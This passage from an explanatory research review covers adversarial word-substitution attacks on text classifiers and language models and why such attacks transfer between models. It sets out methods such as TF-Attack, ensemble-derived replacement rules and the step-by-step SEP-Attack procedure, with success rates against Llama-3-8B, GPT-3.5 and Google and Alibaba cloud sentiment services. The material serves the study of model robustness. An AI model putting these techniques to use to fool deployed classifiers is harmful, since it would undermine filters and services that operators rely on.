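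| Scoring method | Film reviews, deleted | Film reviews, replaced | Sentence pairs, deleted | Sentence pairs, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 | 0.251 | 0.333 |
| Padding token | 0.437 | 0.497 | 0.280 | 0.324 |
| "Unknown" token | 0.446 | 0.505 | 0.374 | 0.364 |
| Marginalized | 0.473 | 0.492 | 0.391 | 0.282 |

Deletion scores best predict the effect of removing words, while marginalized scores best predict the effect of replacing them. Pham and colleagues treat this as a bias in the tests, since each test favors the score that resembles it. For attacks, it is direct evidence that, even on a single model, a word's importance score can differ from the effect of replacing that word. However, the replacement test uses BERT's most likely suggestions, whereas an attacker looks for the most damaging ones.

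If BERT can predict the missing word from its context, the average hardly differs from the original confidence, so the marginalized score is near zero however much the classifier relies on the word. Each word in "hot air balloons" is almost certain given the other two, and all three scored near zero even after the researchers had randomized the classifier's final layer three times. In four further kinds of test, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that marginalizing works better than deleting the word.

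Importance scores computed by removing one word at a time can also miss redundancy. If a review contains two words that would each be enough for a positive rating, deleting either one changes the model's output little, so both get low scores. In Pham and colleagues' tests, deleting a single token lowered accuracy by one to five percentage points, while deleting about half of the tokens lowered it by 16 to 26 points.

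The choice of scoring method can matter a lot on longer texts. Zafar and colleagues removed tokens from IMDB reviews in order of importance until BERT's prediction changed. They had to remove 10% of the tokens when using SHAP scores, 39% with integrated gradients, 46% with the plain gradient and 58% in random order. SHAP may do better partly because it tests combinations of words, which can reveal redundant evidence.

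### How much the choice of ranking matters to an attack

The 2020 benchmark by Yoo and colleagues shows how these differences affect an attack. They kept the victim model, the permitted substitutes and the constraints the same and changed only the order in which words were replaced. The table gives success rates in percent against BERT on two sets of reviews, with the average number of queries in parentheses. The substitutes came from word vectors or from one of two dictionaries, HowNet and WordNet.

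| Order of replacement | Yelp, vectors | Yelp, HowNet | Yelp, WordNet | Short film reviews, vectors | Short film reviews, HowNet | Short film reviews, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 33.7 (189) | 91.9 (364) | 54.3 (238) | 17.0 (29) | 53.6 (59) | 54.0 (40) |
| "Unknown" token | 33.2 (187) | 92.3 (344) | 55.3 (232) | 17.8 (28) | 53.6 (58) | 55.6 (40) |
| Gradient | 33.2 (55) | 77.6 (189) | 53.7 (94) | 19.8 (14) | 56.6 (46) | 53.4 (24) |
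| PWWS | 35.3 (259) | 95.1 (1,300) | 58.2 (395) | 21.0 (41) | 73.6 (205) | 58.2 (71) |
| Random | 29.9 (61) | 72.3 (279) | 53.9 (118) | 17.6 (12) | 48.8 (49) | 53.4 (24) |
| No fixed order | 39.5 (810) | 93.2 (3,668) | 63.2 (1,480) | 20.6 (35) | 78.6 (214) | 59.4 (69) |

Deletion and the "unknown" token give nearly the same success rates here, never more than 1.6 points apart. The gradient order comes within three points of deletion in five of the six columns and needs 22% to 71% fewer queries, because it scores all the words at once. A black-box attack cannot use it, however. In the sixth column, Yelp with HowNet, it falls 14 points behind deletion on the same model and texts.

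The last row shows a greedy search that tries every permitted substitute at every remaining position before each change. It relies only on substitution effects and beats the deletion order in every column, by 1 to 25 points, but it needs four to ten times as many queries on the long Yelp reviews. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend ranking words by importance when texts are long or time is short, and using broader searches otherwise.

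An attack can often change words in quite a different order and succeed at about the same rate, so two models' importance rankings could differ without much effect on how easily an attack fools either model directly. Transfer is more sensitive to the order because the attack stops once the source model errs, and only the words changed by then can affect the target.

### How large a disagreement has to be

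A disagreement between two models is evidence that their designs differ only if it is larger than the disagreement between retrained copies of each model. Both comparisons have to use the same texts and scoring method, because the disagreement between copies depends on both. With SHAP, overlaps between retrained copies ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 across the 16 pairs, so an overlap of 0.55 between two different models would be unremarkable, while 0.30 would point to a real difference. With scaled attention, even 0.35 would be normal for two copies of one classifier.

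For correlations, the earlier approximation for noisy rankings gives a rough threshold. If copies of model A correlate at 0.64 with one another and copies of model B at 0.81, two designs with the same underlying ranking should correlate at about √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72. Only a correlation clearly below 0.72 suggests that design affects the ranking, and judging whether the difference is clear requires several copies of each model.

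The copies should also be pretrained separately. BERT and LLaMA were, while most of the copies described here started from the same pretrained model. If two separately pretrained BERTs disagree more than two fine-tuned copies of one BERT, some of the disagreement between BERT and LLaMA could come from separate pretraining alone. In the comparison by Maiorca and colleagues, attention rankings agreed almost as well between different laboratories' models as between retrained copies, so any effect of design on that measure was probably small.

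The *TF-Attack* plots have no such baseline, so retrained copies of BERT could also differ noticeably in how sharp their scores are.

Retrained copies could also test whether attacks fail to transfer because models rank different words as important. Researchers would measure, on the same texts, how much the copies' rankings overlap and the base transfer rate, which is how often attacks built on one copy also work on another. If copies share only half of their top words but attacks still transfer between them most of the time, a similar disagreement between BERT and LLaMA can't be the main reason attacks fail to transfer between those two models.

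## What theory predicts about rankings and transfer

Whether a disagreement between two models is enough to stop an attack from transferring depends on how changes that hurt one model's performance affect the other's. Most of the theory on this was developed for images and other numerical inputs, where an attacker can make changes as small as they like, so it has to be adapted before it applies to words.

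### Gradient alignment

The usual starting point is an approximation by Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* They measure damage by the loss, a number that rises as a model's answer gets worse. The gradient g lists how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. If the attacker can make a small change of total size ε, the most damaging change to the source follows the source's gradient. On the target, the same change has roughly this effect:

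rise in target's loss ≈ ε × cos(g(source), g(target)) × ‖g(target)‖

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. An attack built directly on the target would have a cosine of 1, so the cosine is the transferred attack's damage as a fraction of a direct attack's. If the cosine is 0.3, the transferred attack does 30% as much damage as a direct one.

Demontis and colleagues derive three quantities from this account. Gradient alignment is the cosine. The size of the target's gradient, ‖g(target)‖, measures how easily a small change can hurt the target. The variability of the source's loss is how much the loss at a given point changes when the source is retrained on a different sample of the same kind of data. If the loss varies a lot, the attack may exploit a weakness that only one trained copy has.

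Gradient alignment between two models is the same in both directions, but gradient size depends only on the target, so the theory allows attacks to transfer better one way than the other. However, Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient sizes are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, which limits their use for comparing very different designs.

They tested the account on classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines, training sources and targets on separate sets of images. When a source and target had better-aligned gradients, their adversarial changes were more similar, and transferred attacks came closer to the success of direct ones. Simpler sources generally transferred better than complex ones of the same type. Fooling the simpler sources also took larger changes, as it did with LLaMA in the film-review experiment. Every source in the comparison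 had the same limit on the size of the change, so larger changes don't explain why the simpler ones transferred better.

Later work turned the approximation into formal bounds. *TRS* (2021) gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of transfer, based on gradient similarity and smoothness, meaning how little a model's gradient changes between nearby inputs. When the models are smoother, the bounds are closer together and gradient similarity predicts transfer better. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) uses a lower bound that depends on the same two properties.

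### Why words strain the account

An attacker who can make large changes to only a few input values should choose those with the largest gradients. This is a kind of importance ranking. The damage to the target then depends on the target's gradients at those few values, so the alignment of the full gradients matters less.

Demontis and colleagues tested this kind of attack on Android malware detectors. They described each app with 5,000 yes-or-no features and let the attack add at most 30. The main findings held. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were easy to fool on the digits, where the attack changed almost every pixel. They were much harder to fool on the apps, because a few changes were unlikely to affect all the trees.

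Replacing a word is a discrete change, more like adding a feature to an app than adjusting a pixel. It has the added problem that even synonyms can have vectors that are far apart, so the gradient at the original word may poorly predict the effect of a substitute.

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of choosing replacements for up to 20% of the words in a text. The table shows their success rates against a word-level CNN.

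| Method | News | Email spam | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose substitutes by gradient | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Try substitutes on the model, one word at a time | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Choose words by gradient, then try substitutes | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

The gradient helped find influential words but was poor at predicting the effect of a substitute. The third method also changed up to five words at a time. That probably helped, because the researchers ran this CNN with some randomness, which can hide the effect of changing a single word.

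Different tokenizers cause a more basic difficulty. Demontis and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which features the target takes as input. If one model splits "superb" into two pieces and another keeps it whole, their gradients have different numbers of entries, so the cosine between them is undefined. One can still compare how the same substitution affects each model's confidence.

### A word-level version

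This derivation is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Suppose possible substitutions lower each model's confidence by m on average, their effects have the same variance on both models, and the effects on the two models have a correlation of r. If a substitution lowers the source model's confidence by d, the best linear prediction of its effect on the target is m + r(d − m). This prediction equals d when r is 1, and m regardless of d when r is 0.

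If the attack replaces k words that each have effect d on the source, and the effects add up, then

expected fall on the target = k(m + r(d − m))

Suppose m is 0.02, d is 0.25, and both models err once their confidence has fallen by 0.40. Two replacements lower the source model's confidence by 0.50, so it errs after the second.

The table shows the expected fall on the target. It also shows how many texts would transfer if the effects had a standard deviation of 0.08 on each model and the target's deviations from the prediction were independent and normally distributed.

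| Correlation r | Expected fall, two words | Expected fall, three words | Texts that transfer, two words | Texts that transfer, three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.086 | 0.129 | under 1% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 0.316 | 0.474 | 18% | 75% |

At a correlation of 0.1, even three words fall far short of the 0.40 needed. At 0.6, three words are enough on average, but an attack that stops after two usually fails.

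The correlation here is between substitution effects. Researchers have measured correlations between language models' word scores that range from about zero to above 0.6. That range would allow either outcome, but the scores measure things other than substitution effects.

### Selection and early stopping

The attack chooses substitutions for their effect on the source model, so that effect is, on average, larger than their effect on other models. The expected gap per word is (1 − r)(d − m), which is 0.092 at a correlation of 0.6 and 0.207 at 0.1. This is regression toward the mean. Similarly, students with the top marks on one exam usually do somewhat less well on the next, because luck contributed to their first result.

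The same should happen between retrained copies of one model. If their substitution effects correlated at 0.7, replacing two words would lower the second copy's score by an expected 0.362, slightly too little to cause an error. So a base transfer rate well below 100% is unsurprising, even though the copies have the same design.

Writing D for the total fall on the source, kd, makes the role of stopping clearer:

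expected fall on the target = rD + (1 − r)km

An attack that stops at the source's first error leaves D only slightly above the amount needed to fool the source. Multiplying D by a correlation below 1 usually brings it below the amount needed to fool an equally confident target. The second term makes up little of the shortfall, because the average substitution does little harm.

A better search can therefore make transfer worse. If the attacker finds one substitute that lowers the source's confidence by 0.41, the source errs at once and the attack stops. At a correlation of 0.6, the expected fall in the target's confidence is 0.254, compared with 0.316 for the two weaker substitutions together. The stronger substitute lowers the target's confidence more than either weaker one does alone, so the text transfers less often only because the attack stops sooner.

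Evidence from outside this model also suggests that attacks transfer better when they continue after the source model first errs. Demontis and colleagues build attacks that make the source as confident as possible in the wrong answer, because earlier work had found that these transfer better than attacks that make the smallest sufficient change. Li and colleagues criticize word attacks that stop at the first success on similar grounds. DeepWordBug, which kept misspelling words after the source had erred, also transferred strongly. However, continuing raises the modification rate, which makes a text more likely to look odd or change its meaning.

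These predictions are about averages. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports that it is hard to predict whether a particular perturbation will fool a particular target, because small changes in the conditions can reverse the result. To measure the role of chance, the researchers built two sets of 10,000 adversarial examples on two surrogates that differed only in their random weights, then tried both sets on 100 target models. Transfer is least predictable when a text lies close to the target's decision boundary, and an attack that stops early will leave many texts there.

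### A flat target

The derivation assumed that substitution effects vary as much on the target model as on the source. If they vary s times as much, the expected fall becomes k(m + rs(d − m)).

Suppose the correlation is 1, so the two models rank the substitutions identically, and s is 0.3, so the target's effects are much flatter. Replacing three words then lowers the source's score by 0.75 but the target's by only 0.267, and the attack fails even though the rankings are identical.

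In the other direction, an attack built on the flat model needs five substitutions to remove 0.40, because the most damaging ones have an effect of only 0.089 each. If two of those five each have an effect of 0.25 on the sharp model, their combined effect of 0.50 is enough to fool it. This reproduces the asymmetry between BERT and LLaMA without any difference in which words matter to the two models, although high confidence could also explain LLaMA's resistance.

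### When words interact

The word-level formula assumes that, on both models, the combined effect of several replacements is the sum of their individual effects. Lei and colleagues prove that this always holds under the first-order approximation, so the gradient account makes the same assumption. On real classifiers, the combined effect can be larger or smaller than the sum.

Replacements may have diminishing returns, so that each further one has less effect than it would alone. Lei and colleagues prove that this holds for a simplified CNN and a very small recurrent network under strict conditions. This property guarantees that a greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible result on the model being attacked, but not on a second model. If the target has diminishing returns, the formula predicts too much transfer.

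Redundant evidence has the opposite effect. Suppose replacing either "superb" or "brilliant" alone lowers the target's score by 0.03, but replacing both lowers it by 0.50. The additive formula predicts a drop of only 0.06 for the pair. Transfer then depends on whether the attack happens to change both words. The CNN proof doesn't cover this case because it applies only to changes that add evidence for the wrong class.

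Interactions between parts of a perturbation may also reduce transfer. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) defines the interaction between two parts as the change in one part's contribution when the other is present. The researchers tested image classifiers and found that, among perturbations of the same total size, those with stronger interactions on the source model did less damage to other models. Attacks transferred better when the researchers penalized interactions while building them, which makes it less likely that the correlation is a coincidence.

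A plausible reason is that the effect of several changes together can depend on how one particular model combines them. Wang and colleagues also prove, under their assumptions, that attacks built in many steps have larger interactions on average than attacks built in one step. If the image result also holds for text, texts from PWWS, which picks its substitutes in advance, should transfer better than TextFooler texts with the same number of changes.

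Testing this on a text with ten replaced words would take about 20 extra queries to the source model, because Wang and colleagues show that the average interaction depends only on what each change contributes alone and what it contributes when all the others are present.

### Shared features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues explain transfer by looking at the data instead of the attack. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if that correlation survives the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. Many useful features aren't robust, but classifiers learn to use them anyway because they improve accuracy. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, so an attack that manipulates those features should fool both.

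To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so that a classifier put each one in a chosen wrong class. They then trained new classifiers on the altered images with the wrong labels. To a person, every training image looks mislabeled. In one version, a fixed rule determined the wrong class, so the features a person could recognize were consistently paired with the wrong label. The new classifiers still labeled 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the imperceptible changes must have contained real information about the classes.

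The researchers also trained five network designs on such a set, built with a network called ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the set, which is expected if transfer comes from shared features.

This account predicts good transfer between models trained on the same data, whatever their design. The digit experiment supports it, since attacks transferred about as well when the source models had only a fifth as much training data as the targets, and none of the same images. For text, however, shared training data was not enough to ensure good transfer. Yuan and colleagues trained all their classifiers for a task on the same standard training set, but a mismatch in tokenization still sharply reduced transfer under PWWS.

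It may still matter a lot. Pretrained models bring in features from other data, and different tokenizers may make different features easy to learn. Some word-replacement rules work against many classifiers, which suggests text models do share fragile features.

The shared-features account also doesn't require every adversarial example to use such features. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial perturbations that don't transfer and found that models couldn't learn a good classifier from them. A greedy word attack selects changes that lower the source model's confidence, whether they exploit shared weaknesses or ones specific to the source. The shared-features account therefore competes with the claim that models rely on different things, but it is compatible with the word-level model. Shared features could explain why the correlation r is above zero,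 while selection and stopping determine how much of the attack transfers at a given r.

According to a newer theory, models trained on similar data might share weaknesses because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A change aimed at one concept therefore also affects others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue that correlations in the data influence which concepts overlap. In small artificial networks, they found that attack transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' overlaps became more similarly arranged.

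They also found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that superposition and robustness affect each other in toy models, but in a real image network it could test only whether robustness affects superposition. For language models, the case rests mostly on their having far more to represent than they have dimensions. Llama 3 8B, for instance, uses vectors of 4,096 numbers to predict which of more than 128,000 tokens comes next.

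If the theory holds for text, the same substitute could activate different overlapping concepts in two models. The models' substitution effects would then correlate less than their deletion scores. Measuring both correlations on the same texts would show how much transfer failure an importance ranking can miss.

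## Attacks that do not take their ranking from the victim

If adversarial texts fail to transfer because each source model ranks words in its own way, taking the ranking from somewhere other than the source model should help. Several attacks take it from an outside language model, a group of models, a small substitute model or the training data. Most of these attacks transfer better than ordinary word-importance attacks, but they usually change several things at once, and the ranking may not be the most important change.

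### A ranking from ChatGPT

Li and colleagues designed TF-Attack around this idea. ChatGPT sorts the words of a text into five levels by how strongly they influence its overall sentiment. The words within a level have no order, so the attack replaces them in parallel, whereas BERT-Attack replaces one word at a time. TF-Attack finds substitutes much as BERT-Attack does, but tries more of them for words in the higher levels.

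The sorting takes a single request to ChatGPT, however long the text is, and no queries to the model under attack. Claude could also follow the instructions, but openly available models with 7 to 30 billion parameters mostly couldn't. In a test on 100 texts, attacks succeeded 71% to 85% of the time with Claude's levels, depending on the wording of the request, and 80% to 89% with ChatGPT's.

Li and colleagues then tested the film reviews altered by TF-Attack on the same models as in the BERT-Attack matrix. The table shows TF-Attack's success rate minus BERT-Attack's, in percentage points. The averages, recomputed from the cells, exclude cases where the source and target are the same model.

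| Tested on | Built on CNN | Built on LSTM | Built on BERT | Built on LLaMA | Built on Baichuan | Average as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | −2.2 | +33.8 | +58.5 | +37.4 | +24.0 | +38.4 |
| LSTM | +22.4 | −3.8 | +31.2 | +45.8 | +29.4 | +32.2 |
| BERT | +21.4 | +26.0 | +2.2 | +25.4 | +25.6 | +24.6 |
| LLaMA | +24.0 | +26.8 | +41.8 | +12.4 | +24.4 | +29.3 |
| Baichuan | +22.2 | +20.6 | +22.4 | +21.6 | +4.4 | +21.7 |
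| ChatGPT | +14.8 | +18.6 | +22.4 | +22.4 | +18.8 | +19.4 |

On models other than the source, the success rate rose by 14.8 to 58.5 percentage points. The average over all 25 such pairings rose from about 17% to about 45%. The individual gains are probably less exact than they look. The table implies a success rate of 98.5% on LLaMA itself, but two other tables in the paper give 87.7% and 91.8%, apparently for the same model and dataset.

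The average gain was smallest on ChatGPT, although ChatGPT had supplied the ranking. If transfer had been poor mainly because the source and the target ranked words differently, ChatGPT should have shown the largest gain. This isn't conclusive, because the levels come from ChatGPT's answers and may not match what its classifications depend on. ChatGPT may also be harder to fool than the other targets.

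TF-Attack also reversed the asymmetry between BERT and LLaMA. With BERT-Attack, texts built on LLaMA fooled BERT nearly twice as often as texts built on BERT fooled LLaMA. With TF-Attack, texts built on BERT fooled LLaMA 50.5% of the time, and texts built on LLaMA fooled BERT 42.0% of the time. So the direction in which attacks transfer better depends on the attack as well as on the two models.

### Typos, paraphrases and late stopping

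TF-Attack also adds disturbances of nine possible kinds to the text, including typing errors, extra punctuation, deleted words, added neutral words, a meaningless user handle, a new word order and a paraphrase by ChatGPT. A small neural network sets the mix according to the text's length and structure. A paraphrase changes the input to every model, whichever words the source model relied on, so it could improve transfer however the words are ranked.

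Li and colleagues also add random noise when they measure how much a replacement lowers the source model's confidence. This makes the attack less likely to stop as soon as the source model makes a mistake. Stopping later should also help the attack transfer, whatever ranking it uses.

The researchers write that these additions significantly improve transfer and would work with almost any word attack. They don't report how well BERT-Attack's texts transfer with the same additions, a comparison that would show how much the new ranking contributes.

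ChatGPT determines which words the attack changes first, but the attack still chooses substitutes by whether they lower the source model's confidence enough. The substitutes can therefore fit the source model too closely even when the ranking comes from elsewhere.

### Borrowed rankings on the attacked model

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues ran BERT-Attack and TF-Attack on the fine-tuned LLaMA, changing only the order in which the attacks targeted words. They tested three orders. The figures match their results for IMDB reviews. Similarity is a score from a sentence-comparison model, where 1 means identical meaning.

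| Attack | Word order | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | LLaMA's importance scores | 84.2% | 9.9% | 0.78 |
| BERT-Attack | ChatGPT's levels | 86.9% | 9.2% | 0.83 |
| BERT-Attack | Random | 75.3% | 18.4% | 0.47 |
| TF-Attack | LLaMA's importance scores | 86.3% | 10.4% | 0.77 |
| TF-Attack | ChatGPT's levels | 87.7% | 9.9% | 0.81 |
| TF-Attack | Random | 77.8% | 17.4% | 0.51 |

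Attacks using the random order still succeeded 75.3% to 77.8% of the time, but they had to change almost twice as many words. This agrees with the earlier finding that ranking mostly reduces the number of changes needed. ChatGPT's levels worked at least as well as LLaMA's own scores and cut the running time by at least 70%.

The experiment didn't test transfer, but it does bear on whether models rely on different words. ChatGPT's levels halved the number of changes on LLaMA compared with a random order. If the two models relied on completely different words, the levels would have been no better than random. Part of the reduction could come from trying more substitutes for words at the higher levels, but the two models probably rely on many of the same words.

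*Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) gets its word ranking from a network trained on a dataset similar to the victim's, such as business reviews when the victim classifies film reviews. This network, called the selector, picks a fixed number of words from each text, and a second network, trained alongside it, has to predict the label from those words alone. This training pushes the selector toward the words that carry the most information about the label. The attacker then discards the second network and ranks the words of a new text by the selector's scores.

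The attack then proceeds almost exactly like TextFooler, trying each substitute word on the victim. Hossam and colleagues report that it matches or exceeds the success of the best earlier attacks with fewer queries. They give results for whichever substitute dataset worked best, but a real attacker might not know which one to choose.

Ranking words without querying the victim can save only a limited share of queries, because TextFooler uses most of its queries to test substitutes. On an average IMDB review of 215 words, scoring the words takes 216 of the roughly 1,134 queries that an attack on BERT needs. If nothing else changed, eliminating those 216 queries would cut the total by about a fifth.

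Explain2Attack's success is weaker evidence of agreement between models than the halved modification rate in the LLaMA experiment, because a random order often has nearly the same success rate as an importance ranking. Still, both results show that an attack can fool a model using a ranking from elsewhere, as long as it can test the substitutes on that model. The substitutes are therefore a more likely obstacle to transfer than the ranking.

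### Several source models at once

An attacker can make both the ranking and the substitutes less specific to one model by averaging the outputs of a group of models, called an ensemble. Yuan and colleagues' ensemble attack lowers the average logit of the correct label, so a substitution that strongly affects only one model counts for less than one that strongly affects them all.

They used a genetic algorithm to choose the members from their pool of 63 classifiers. It starts with random groups of a fixed size and scores each group by its coverage. For each model in the pool, it takes the transfer rate from the group's best member, using whichever of the two attacks transfers worse, then averages these rates over the pool. It merges high-scoring groups, draws new groups from the merged sets and occasionally swaps a member for another model. The researchers compared its choices with a senior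 researcher's, who began with the model whose texts transferred best and added models that differed from it in tokenization, architecture and embedding.

The ensembles transferred better than single source models. In some cases their transfer rate exceeded the average base transfer rate, which is the rate between retrained copies of one classifier. The algorithm usually beat the human expert, especially with small ensembles. Adding models beyond the sixth brought less and less benefit.

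Simple statistics predict this leveling off. Suppose that substitution effects have the same variance on every model and that the effects on any two models correlate at r. The average effect over N source models then correlates with the effect on a new target at

r√N / √(1 + (N − 1)r)

If r is 0.3, six source models raise the correlation from 0.30 to 0.46, and twelve raise it only to 0.50. Adding more models can't raise it above √0.3, about 0.55, because the target responds to some changes in ways that none of the sources do. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any r between 0 and 1.

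An ensemble's success doesn't show whether rankings or substitutes had been the problem, because it averages both.

### Replacement rules that need no queries

Yuan and colleagues went further and condensed an ensemble of six models into fixed rules. Each rule names a label, a word and a substitute. One rule for positive film reviews, for example, replaces "average" with "mediocre". To rank the rules, they make each replacement throughout the training texts and measure

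[g(y | x) − g(y | x′)] + Σ [g(z | x′) − g(z | x)]

Here x and x′ are the texts before and after the replacement, g is the ensemble's logit for a label, y is the correct label, and the sum runs over all other labels z. A rule's priority is the average of this quantity over all the texts where the rule applies. The attack on a new text applies the matching rules in order of priority until it has changed the permitted share of words, which is at most 30%.

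The attack replaces words in order of how much each substitution usually harms the ensemble. No model scores the new text at any point, so the order does not reflect how much any model relies on a word in that text.

For comparison, the researchers also ranked rules without using any classifier. They computed how strongly each word is associated with each label in the training data, and prioritized rules that replace words typical of the correct label with words typical of another label. The table shows success rates in percent. The LSTM, CNN and BERT rows are for representative models of each type.

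| Dataset and target | Rules from the ensemble | Rules from word-label statistics | PWWS, direct attack | Genetic attack, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, all 63 models | 69.0 | 39.6 | 69.1 | 82.4 |
| AG News, LSTM | 75.9 | 45.1 | 64.1 | 80.7 |
| AG News, CNN | 75.1 | 39.7 | 76.1 | 88.7 |
| AG News, BERT | 33.0 | 19.7 | 33.2 | 65.5 |
| Movie reviews, all 63 models | 87.7 | 79.0 | 92.0 | 95.8 |
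| Movie reviews, LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 95.2 | 97.4 |
| Movie reviews, CNN | 89.1 | 84.3 | 93.5 | 96.6 |
| Movie reviews, BERT | 58.3 | 45.1 | 78.5 | 92.8 |

The ensemble's rules used no queries and did as well on AG News as PWWS, which averaged 176 queries per text. The genetic attack did better than both but needed 381.

The rules reached only 33.0% on BERT, but PWWS did no better when it attacked BERT directly, so the low figure reflects BERT's resistance to limited synonym changes more than a failure to transfer. But on movie reviews, the rules were 20 points behind PWWS on BERT, so the ensemble missed weaknesses there that a direct attack could find.

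The comparison with PWWS favors the rules in one respect. PWWS stops replacing words as soon as the victim makes a mistake, while the rules continue up to the limit, which would be 12 words in a 40-word news item. The 63 models also include the six in the ensemble.

A second experiment avoids the overlap. The researchers repeated the procedure for entailment and tested the new rules on ESIM, DecompAtt and XLNet, three models outside the pool. The rules succeeded 72.4%, 73.8% and 68.4% of the time, respectively. Direct attacks by TextFooler succeeded 72.9%, 75.8% and 67.7% of the time, using about 24 queries per text.

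One fixed list of substitutions fools dozens of classifiers, so those classifiers must react similarly to many of the substitutions. Differences in importance therefore probably do not prevent transfer in general.

Some of this agreement seems to come from associations between words and labels in the training data. The rules based on word-label statistics fooled the 63 models on 79.0% of movie reviews, so most of the models had apparently learned the same associations. This fits the shared-features account of transfer. It also explains why the rules might work less well on a model that learned much of its language from other text, as BERT did.

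However, some of the associations reflect real differences in meaning. A review that calls a film "mediocre" is less favorable than one that calls it "average", so a classifier should give it a lower score.

### Replacing too many words, then restoring some

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, combine an ensemble with a different kind of search. They start from five classifiers: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, an LSTM and a CNN. To attack one of them, they use the other four as surrogates and measure the ensemble's confidence by

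δ(x) = Σ w(n) × [p(n, y | x) − p(n, z | x)]

where p(n, y | x) is the probability that surrogate n gives to the correct label y, z is its most probable wrong label, and w(n) is the surrogate's weight.

The attacker can't know which surrogates most resemble the victim, so SEP-Attack runs with four sets of weights. It draws many sets at random and selects four that differ strongly from one another, using a technique from recommendation systems, where it prevents near-identical items from being shown together.

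For each set of weights, the attack then takes these steps:

1. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far δ falls.
2. It replaces words in that order, each with the synonym that lowers δ most, until the text is further from the original than the rules of the attack allow. The final limit is 0.15 on a measure of distance, but at this stage the attack may go to 0.20.
3. It restores original words one at a time, always choosing the one whose return leaves δ lowest, until the text is back within the limit.
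4. It repeats the procedure ten times and keeps every result.

This produces 40 candidate texts. SEP-Attack swaps some of the replaced words in each candidate for close synonyms and averages δ over the resulting neighbors. A low average suggests that the candidate doesn't depend on exact wording, so it should be more likely to work on another model. The attacker submits the ten best candidates, and the attack counts as successful if any of them fools the victim.

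The restoring step partly corrects the deletion ranking because it measures what each substitute contributes when all the others are in place. This accounts for how the substitutes work together and lets the attack restore an original word that ranked high but had a weak substitute.

When Liu and colleagues tested individual components, raising the temporary limit made the largest clear difference. An increase from 0.175 to 0.20 raised success against BERT from 50.2% to 58.8% on AG News and from 86.7% to 93.0% on Yelp reviews. A further increase to 0.225 added about one percentage point.

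The other two components mattered less. Using random weights instead of deliberately varied ones lowered success on AG News from 58.8% to 57.3%, and skipping the selection by neighborhood lowered it to 58.4%. With the paper's settings, a text of up to 50 words gets only one neighbor, which may be why the selection barely helps on short texts.

On Yelp reviews, the two components probably add 3.3 and 0.3 points. The attack reaches 89.7% with random weights and 92.7% without selection, compared with 93.0% for the full attack in the main results. The corresponding table shows larger effects because it lists the full attack at 99.1%, but that is the attack's IMDB figure in the main results and was probably copied by mistake.

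### Large language models and commercial services

Liu and colleagues also tried SEP-Attack on three large language models and on the sentiment services of Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud, using ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN as surrogates. The table compares its success rates, in percent, with those of Yuan and colleagues' rules and of a plain ensemble attack, which runs TextFooler on the surrogates.

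| Target | AG News: plain ensemble | AG News: rules | AG News: SEP-Attack | Yelp: plain ensemble | Yelp: rules | Yelp: SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.3 | 18.8 | 38.7 | 9.1 | 12.2 | 65.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5 | 20.4 | 41.6 | 16.8 | 22.3 | 72.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.8 | 15.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 | 14.5 | 64.4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not tested | not tested | not tested | 18.6 | 9.8 | 64.1 |
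| Google Cloud | not tested | not tested | not tested | 16.5 | 18.6 | 75.3 |

The plain ensemble and SEP-Attack both get their initial ranking by deletion on surrogates, but SEP-Attack succeeded about seven times as often on Llama-3-8B for Yelp reviews. The origin of the ranking can't explain that difference. The two attacks differ in how they search, whether they vary the weights and how many attempts they make.

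The number of attempts could explain much of these success rates. If ten texts each had an independent 4.8% chance of fooling Llama-3-8B, at least one would succeed 38.7% of the time, the result on AG News. The 65.0% on Yelp would require a chance of about 10% per text. Because the candidates are variations on one original, their chances aren't independent, and the average success rate of a single text is probably higher than these estimates. Liu and colleagues also gave the other ensemble methods ten attempts, but the plain ensemble attack, as they describe it, produces only one text.

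The tests on commercial services used only 100 reviews. On Google Cloud, SEP-Attack beat the best query-based attack, which was allowed 100 queries per text, by 38 points. On Alibaba Cloud, it led by only 4.3 points, which could easily be chance. The paper appeared in 2026, but none of the language models it used is current.

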